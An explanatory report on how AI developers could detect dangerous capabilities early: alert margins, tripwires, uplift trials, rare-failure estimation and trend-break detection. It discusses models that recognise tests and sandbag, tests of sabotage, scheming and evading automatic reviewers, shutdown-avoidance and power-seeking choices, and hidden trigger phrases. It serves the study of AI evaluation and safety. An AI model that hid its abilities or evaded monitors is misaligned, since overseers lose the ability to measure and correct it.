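| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |

With three months to respond, the alarm for the 40-hour threshold would have to sit at about 8 hours.

Better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, lowers it further. If users later find ways to make the model 1.5 times as able as it was in the test, 35% falls to 24%, and 21% falls to 14%. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the kinds of tools and computing power it expects later systems to have.

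In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of substantial underestimation to be low. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. If ability doubles every four months, models become 1.7 times as able in three months and 2.8 times in six. The longer interval is therefore worthwhile only if rushed tests would have underestimated the models by a further factor of about 1.7.

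Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. In an example in the current policy, "effective" scale, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last just under ten months. But Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not confidently make the predictions this required. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

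The arithmetic also assumes smooth growth. In the 2024 review, Anthropic saw minimal risk in the missing buffer because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale. If capabilities jump fivefold from one model to the next, a 2.8-fold margin is too small, however often the company tests.

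The percentages also don't carry over to ordinary test scores. A model at 35% of the critical time horizon won't necessarily answer 35% of the questions on a test, and a rise from 90% to 95% may take longer than a rise from 30% to 60%. Margins would be easier to set with a measure that moves steadily with progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have proposed basing shared capability limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still pass the capability threshold through better elicitation.

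### Tripwires and their components

A margin below the critical level is useful only if that level is set correctly. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes five criteria for choosing tripwires, abilities that a developer commits in advance to meet with particular safeguards. There should be a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones at once. The ability should carry a nontrivial chance of causing losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of causing losses above $10 billion. Its description should be concrete enough to guide the design of a test, and it should be an ability that might emerge fairly soon.

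The fourth criterion leads to what Karnofsky calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for decisions. In one example, a model would guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but designers can work back from it and build a cheaper test for any skill that the amateur's success would require. A model that fails a cheaper test would probably fail the limit eval too, but a pass shows only that one obstacle is gone. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe, and Karnofsky argues that developers should then act as though it might well have the dangerous ability.

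Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a warning system based on precursory capabilities, which are skills a model must have before it can perform a more dangerous action. The system would group these skills into zones according to how close they bring a model to unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each skill as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would then warn one another. A regulator would see a model move through several zones instead of hearing about it only when it crossed the final threshold.

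Whether the components predict the whole depends on how they combine. Take a task with ten steps, all of which must succeed, and assume that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another:

| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Testing the components of a task can reveal progress that a test of the whole task would miss. If a model had a 50% chance of success on each of ten steps, it would complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, and most testers would never see it succeed. Component tests would show the 50% success rate. However, a rise from 90% to 99% on each step looks modest, yet it takes the model from failing the whole task most of the time to completing it nine times in ten. The alarm threshold for component scores therefore has to be well below the level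 at which they look impressive.

The steps of a real task also aren't independent. A model will do better than the table's estimate if it notices and corrects its own mistakes, and worse if it can perform every step on request but can't work out which comes next. The model may also not need a skill that seems essential if the user already has it, so a model that is harmless when used by an amateur may be dangerous when used by a chemist. A developer could check how well performance on the components predicts performance on the whole task by recording both over several generations of models, preferably on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

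### How biology trials can miss a real effect

For biological weapons, the closest thing to a test of the whole task is an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. Early results show that studies with small samples can easily miss a real effect.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily have arisen by chance.

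The study was so small that it was unlikely to find a statistically significant difference. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With about 25 experts in each group, a study reaches the usual target of 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points, that would be 1.6 points, nearly double the difference that OpenAI observed. The result was therefore weak evidence that there was some benefit and very weak evidence that there was none.

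In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more realistic trial. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole workflow, which was the main outcome.

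The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI. By a standard approximation, four successes against five are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 80% in the completion rate to a rise of about 180%. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people in each group.

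The individual tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. The pooled estimate is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect and a 2.5-fold uplift, so the trial shows neither that AI helped nor that any help was small. But it makes a fivefold uplift on a typical task very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models in that laboratory.

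Some values inside the interval are more plausible than others. If uncertainty about the ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate implies about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and about a 13% chance that it more than doubled success. A 13% chance is enough to justify action if missing a real danger is at least seven times as bad as responding to a false alarm.

Even a modest uplift per task could matter over a sequence of tasks. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely on each of three tasks, completing all three becomes 2.7 times as likely. The low completion rate in the AI group shows no sign of such an effect, but the whole trial had only nine successes, too few to rule it out.

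Trials also take time. Hong and colleagues published results for mid-2025 models in 2026, at least half a year later. If the relevant abilities doubled every four months, the newest models were by then at least 2.8 times as capable as those in the trial. Uplift studies are therefore better suited to checking whether cheaper tests measure what they are meant to than to giving early warning.

### Saturated tests and precautionary classification

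Cheap tests are fast, but they become saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. If one model scores 97% and its much more capable successor scores 98%, readers can tell almost nothing from the scores about how near either model is to the critical level. An alarm set at 60% on such a test will go off for every new model.

Karnofsky expected this in 2024, when most tests were far easier than the dangerous tasks they were meant to represent. A low score on an easy test is reassuring, but a high score leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI combines automated tests, which it can run on every new model, with occasional deeper studies to check them. As models approach the maximum score on the automated tests, OpenAI has to rely more on the deeper studies.

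In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research as then defined, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although its policy would have required a case addressing that risk only after the model crossed the threshold.

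A company can go further and use precautionary classification, treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company can show otherwise. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. After further evaluations, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold.

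The precaution gave OpenAI 25 more days during development, when it could still strengthen its safeguards before release. The company also kept the same protections for GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that Help Net Security reported at the Critical level eight weeks later. However, one confirmed case doesn't show that such warnings are usually right, and OpenAI made both the warning and the judgment that confirmed it.

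Google applies this kind of caution in its definition of the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Under such a definition, better tests can lower the alarm rate and worse tests can raise it, even if the models don't change. A company that classifies every model as dangerous because its tests are poor also learns little about which models need the most expensive safeguards. A precautionary classification works best when it is temporary and comes with a date for a more thorough test.

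### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model performs in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the problem is unusually tidy or the company in the scenario doesn't exist. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It may also deliberately do worse at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

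Repeating a test does not correct for sandbagging. If a model can do 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails half of those, testers would estimate its success rate at about 30%, give or take 9 percentage points after 100 attempts and 1 point after 10,000. The extra attempts would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate. A second test would add little if the model recognised that one too. If sandbagging halved a model's apparent time horizon, testers would lose one doubling time of warning, or four months in the earlier example.

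Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging either by using elicitation strong enough to overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could do if it tried. The second response needs some evidence of how much the model is holding back. Apollo Research has since argued that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Anthropic wants the external reviewers of its risk reports to know how evaluations can mislead, and it lists as one of its own limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

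Developers can test how well a model can conceal its capabilities. But a model that is good enough at concealment might also hide that skill, so these tests are most trustworthy while models are still bad at it. This is a reason to set the alarm for concealment at an especially low level.

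## Estimating abilities and behaviours that almost never show up in tests

Some dangerous abilities and behaviours are so rare that ordinary tests will probably miss them. If a behaviour has probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A company that tests it in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing this even once. If people then have ten million conversations with the chatbot each day, it will give the advice about 100 times daily. This is why Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that developers never observed to become prominent after release.

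Even if a behaviour never appears in a test, the result limits how common the behaviour can be. After *n* trials without it, the 95% upper bound on its rate is approximately 3/*n*. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no occurrences in *n* trials. After 10,000 trials without the behaviour, the bound is 0.03%, which would still allow 3,000 occurrences a day at ten million uses a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without an occurrence.

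*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples of how developers and researchers report failure rates of zero. One study of scheming found that an OpenAI model never misgraded work in 2,800 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 930. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. A rate of zero is informative only when the number of trials is also known.

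Measuring how often a rare event happens is harder still. A tester needs to observe the event roughly 100 times to estimate its rate to within about 20%, so an event that happens once in 100,000 trials would require about ten million trials. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer rare events from more common ones.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A near-zero success rate can be an early sign of an ability only if the ability develops gradually. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

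In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps could come from how researchers score the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that all-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps, while continuous scores show smooth and predictable change. When an answer has many tokens (words or parts of words) and all of them must be right, steady gains on each token can leave the score near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly, as in the ten-step task in the previous section.

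Small tests can hide progress too. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions. If three successive models had success rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, all three would probably score zero on that test, even though the success rate rose tenfold each time.

However, changing the score does not always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. They replaced pass/fail scores on two multiple-choice exams with the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and with the squared error of its probabilities. Both measures still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities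 by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found jumps in continuous scores on two benchmarks. They add that in many practical settings the all-or-nothing result is what matters. For example, a program that completes most of the steps needed to break into a computer still has not gained access.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Early warning, though, only requires a practical measurement that changes before the pass rate does. The evidence suggests that such a measurement exists for some tasks, but a developer can't assume that one will exist for the next task.

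### Sampling until the model succeeds

If a test is too coarse, the model can make many more attempts at each question. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering a question until *r* answers are correct or it reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. If it needs *K* attempts, its estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. Small models that had seemed unable to do a task succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and their success rate rose steadily with size.

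Hu and colleagues set *r* to only 1 or 2 to save computing time, which makes the estimates too high on average. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and the model stops at its first success, the average estimate is about seven in 1,000, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. Stopping at the second success reduces the average to about two in 1,000. Using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) instead would remove the bias if *r* is at least 2 and the model doesn't reach the limit.

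The next step was to forecast a larger model's success rate. Hu and colleagues assumed that the rate follows exp(−*cN*^−*α*), where *N* is the number of parameters (roughly, a model's size) and *c* and *α* are constants estimated from the data. The formula gives a straight line when log(−log(success rate)) is plotted against log *N*, so a forecaster can extend the line to a larger model. They fitted it to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion:

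| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series of models | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

These forecasts are good, but they cover only a small increase in scale. The larger model had 1.6 times as many parameters, and because Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion, training it took about 2.6 times as much computing power. In the example from Anthropic's policy, effective scale grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a factor of 2.6 would give about five months of warning.

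On five of eight other tasks, which required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples, performance improved at an increasing rate as models grew, so a straight-line forecast would have been too low. On the remaining three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so Hu and colleagues had nothing to extrapolate from at that size. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one which is weak in small models may dominate in larger ones. A curve that assumes two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but they did not use it to make predictions, and they describe their test of the explanation as superficial.

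The extra attempts provide more lead time when the success rate rises slowly. Suppose each generation of models succeeds ten times as often as the last. A test with 300 attempts has a 95% chance of detecting an ability whose success rate is 1%. A test with 300,000 attempts has the same chance of detecting it at 0.001%, three generations earlier. A developer could set an alert threshold at 0.001%.

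PassUntil works only if someone can mark 300,000 answers. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no one can try out 300,000 laboratory protocols. The method also does not yet suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing can score 25%. It works best in fields such as hacking, where answers are easy to check. But easy checking also helps an attacker, who could make 100,000 attempts, if each is cheap, and keep the one that works.

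### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further, often on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and that with more examples the ability appears in even weaker models. This suggests a way to forecast an ability that today's models lack. A researcher fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data, records how good a model must be for the ability to appear with each amount, and extrapolates to estimate how good a model must be with almost no data.

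Snell and colleagues use the formula *E* = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*, where *E* is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, *D* is the number of training examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants fitted to the data. To predict when an ordinary model will have the ability, they set *D* to the small number of examples that a user might include in a prompt.

They tried this on four benchmarks using OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula only to versions of the model with 3 billion parameters, then checked its predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions were close, with errors below 0.1 on the scale used for the loss. They then removed the best of the small models to see how early the method could have given the same answer:

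| Benchmark | Computing power needed for the ability, relative to the models used to predict it | Warning if effective scale grows ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 8 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 7 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 5 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 4 months |

A company that needs three months to build safeguards would have time to spare in the first two cases and very little in the last. These figures may be optimistic, because Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks and already knew when the larger models had gained the abilities. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though predictions from both weaker and stronger models succeeded.

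They also forecast a result that was not yet known. On APPS, a difficult programming test, Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of problems, and the 70-billion model solved 0.16%. On a test of 5,000 problems, that would be two solutions against eight, a difference that could be chance. After fine-tuning the models, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained in the same way on the same data, so the forecast shows that the method can be applied to a harder task but not that it is accurate there.

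Changes in training are a problem for this approach. Snell and colleagues warn that two models with the same pretraining loss may have different abilities if they differ in architecture or if one learned from another model's outputs. Training in step-by-step reasoning could have a similar effect, since it can improve a model's answers without a matching fall in its pretraining loss. Fine-tuning may also reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a developer would have to collect examples of it and train a model on them, which is itself risky.

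Another method requires no model training. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues used patterns across many model families to predict performance from standard benchmark scores instead of the computing power used in training. An outsider could do this without access to a developer's unfinished models. Ruan and colleagues also registered predictions in advance and later compared them with newly released models, which is a stronger test than fitting a formula to known results. But the forecast assumes that the past relationship between standard benchmarks and the ability of interest still holds. If a new training method improves hacking much more than general exam scores, the forecast will be too low.

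*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several of these methods, and the use of simpler proxy tasks whose results correlate with later abilities. It reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. Predictions still reach only a modest distance ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for GPT-4, but OpenAI was predicting further progress in abilities that smaller models already had.

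### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Rare behaviours present a different problem, because the model stays the same while the number of uses grows. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and then comply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, so much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest.

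Their method predicts how high that maximum will climb as the number of queries grows. It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

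In this formula, *ψ* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert the result back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and the riskiest reaches 0.1%. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

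| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few riskiest queries in the test. If the riskiest one had reached 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the prediction for 100,000 queries would be 5.9%, nearly three times as high.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000.

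The average error was larger than these figures suggest, at 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. If the 72% above and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A bias towards overestimating is useful in a safety test, but a developer couldn't tell in advance which forecasts were bad.

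They also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. When they used 1,000 queries to predict the results of up to 500,000, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. This risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour, because many small chances add up.

Other tests concerned how models might act when companies give them different instructions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by a factor of only about 1.15 on average. The error rose to a factor of about 1.5 when no instructions in the test had made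 the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a warning is most useful. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths, finding a pattern, and predicting how cold the water is further down. Such a prediction can be wrong because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and the method carries a similar risk. Jones and colleagues expect that their forecasts could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, more than twice the longest range they tested. Their errors also tended to grow as they extrapolated further.

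### Making rare failures common enough to count

In most of the chemical and biological tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence. A program can calculate this probability without generating any answers, but it may be far below the true risk because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with generated answers, which required much more computation.

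Later work shows that testing only one answer per request can miss much of a model's risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B did no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but it did worse over many.

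Another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests, even if the model being tested never gave any. Olmo's result suggests that the judge was much more accurate than this, because a false-alarm rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have flagged more than 18% of Olmo's requests. If the judge was equally accurate on all the models, its mistakes can account for only a small part of Llama's 74%.

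Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate such rates with fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the original would give it once in 50,000, each appearance counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Its estimates are a better input for Jones and colleagues' approach than the probability of one sentence.

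Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates by reversing the changes that safety training makes to a model. In one example, they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare two secret codes without the time taken revealing anything about them. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically failed in 2,000 attempts, so a developer couldn't tell whether the training had helped. The method, ALE, reverses the change that training made to each token's probability and continues past the original model until failures are common. At one setting, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The logarithm of the failure rate falls in a roughly straight line on the way back to the fine-tuned model, so they could extend the line to estimate the failure rate where failures are too rare to observe.

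Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. ALE estimated rates of about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 marked attempts, whereas direct measurement could take hundreds of thousands. Its estimates were much more accurate than those of Jones and colleagues, but the problem was easier, because ALE estimates how often known prompts produce a specified failure and does not predict what a larger set of queries will contain. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and it bends once failures become very common.

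Both methods need more access to a company's private models than outsiders usually have. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and ALE needs two versions of the model with full token probabilities from each. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It repeatedly checks unfinished answers and devotes more of its sampling to those for which the model's internal signals suggest that a failure is likely, so it still requires access to the model's internals.

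Amplification can also change which failures are most common. Suppose an altered coding model usually leaks passwords by printing them on the screen, while the original more often saves them in a public file. Measuring only the first kind of leak would underestimate the original's total. Reichherzer and colleagues saw this problem in longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. Correcting the count by importance sampling sometimes produced large errors there, which extending the line avoided.

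At still lower rates, some methods return an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Some existing methods often failed to find any input that produced the event, and another tended to overestimate its probability. The paper's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common stages. For example, if an event requires nine stages, and each has a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened, the event has a probability of one in a billion. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but the method that overestimated could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

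The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, limited to harmful answers, with broader ones that include any failure to refuse and even gibberish. The models' relative failure rates changed with the definition. Whichever definition a developer uses, models with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold or more in expected failures after release.

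### When users' queries differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as those in the test, and did not study what happens if they don't. Even a small change can matter. If a behaviour occurs once in every ten million queries, it will appear about once a day in a service that receives ten million queries a day. If users then change the wording of 0.1% of those queries in a way that raises the rate to one in 1,000, those 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour about ten times a day, but the original test would still give the same result.

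Ordinary rewording can have effects of this size. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the target model's safeguards. The riskiest rewording of one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but a few thousand answers would be enough to confirm the second.

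They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so most of those in the second group were very similar to some in the first. The experiment shows that the method can predict the risk from new versions of familiar requests. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for new kinds of request, or for attackers who change their approach after each refusal.

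Some behaviours would give these methods no signal. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, and the test doesn't include that phrase, the highest elicitation probabilities will come from other queries, and the line fitted through them will not account for the trigger. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them causes the same problem.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using users' actual queries. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability as a leading indicator and estimate how much longer the service could run at low risk. This would reduce the gap between test queries and real ones and show whether the scores still followed the predicted line. The first warning might still come too late if users discovered a dangerous new wording and shared it quickly.

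## Detecting a change of pace in capability measurements

The safe margin between an alert threshold and a critical level depends on how fast models improve, so a company that keeps using an old doubling time after progress has sped up will get its warnings too late. The speedup is hard to detect because test scores are noisy, record-setting models arrive only every few months, and one unusually good model can look like the start of a new trend.

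### Cumulative sums and broken lines

A change point is the moment at which a series of measurements starts to follow a different level or trend. One way to catch it as data arrive is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control. The analyst fits the old trend, uses it to predict each new measurement, and adds up the departures from the predictions:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

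Here *z*ₜ is the latest departure, measured in standard deviations, and *k* is a small allowance, often 0.5, that stops ordinary noise from building up. The sum *S* can't fall below zero, so a run of weak models doesn't hide a later acceleration. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

A low limit gives faster warnings and more false ones. With *k* = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed errors, the averages are roughly these:

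| Limit *h* | Measurements until a false alarm, if nothing changes | Measurements needed to catch a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 70 | 5 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |

A factory can take ten measurements in an hour, but if AI developers set six new records a year, ten measurements take 20 months. However, a faster trend moves further from the old one with every measurement, so CUSUM detects it sooner than it would detect a fixed shift of one standard deviation.

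Piecewise regression looks back over a finished series and estimates when the break occurred. It fits two lines instead of one:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*) + *d* · [*t* ≥ *τ*]

The bracket equals 1 from the break date *τ* onwards and 0 before it. *b* is the old rate of progress, *c* is the change in that rate, and *d* is a one-off jump. The analyst tries many values of *τ* and keeps the one that fits best. This search can find breaks that aren't there. If 20 independent dates each had a 5% chance of falsely looking like a break, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but an analyst who doesn't correct for the search will still be overconfident.

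A line with a bend also always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore compared several curves by how well they predicted held-out data. On three of four capability measures, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. A pair of independent lines did best on those three. The two lines don't have to meet, so they allow for a jump as well as a change of slope.

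### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024

One of the three measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in 2025 with nearly 40 benchmarks, partly to reveal changes in the pace of progress. A statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using systems tested on several benchmarks, so the index can still distinguish between systems after any one benchmark is saturated. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between two scores has meaning, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends.

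Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward, an acceleration of about 90%. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

How soon could someone have noticed? GPT-4 Turbo, in its April 2024 version, scored 127.6. At 8 points a year, the best score should have reached about 131 in September and 133 in December. OpenAI released o1-preview in September and o1 in December. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini, a smaller model from the same September release, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Using that figure for both models gives:

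| Model | Predicted by old trend | Actual | Departure (standard deviations) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 131.0 | 135.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| o1, December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

The alarm would have been triggered in December with a limit of 5, eight months after the break, or in September with a limit of 2.5, based on one model. The December alarm is fairly robust, because the sum would still reach 6.0 if GPT-4 Turbo's score were 2 points too low.

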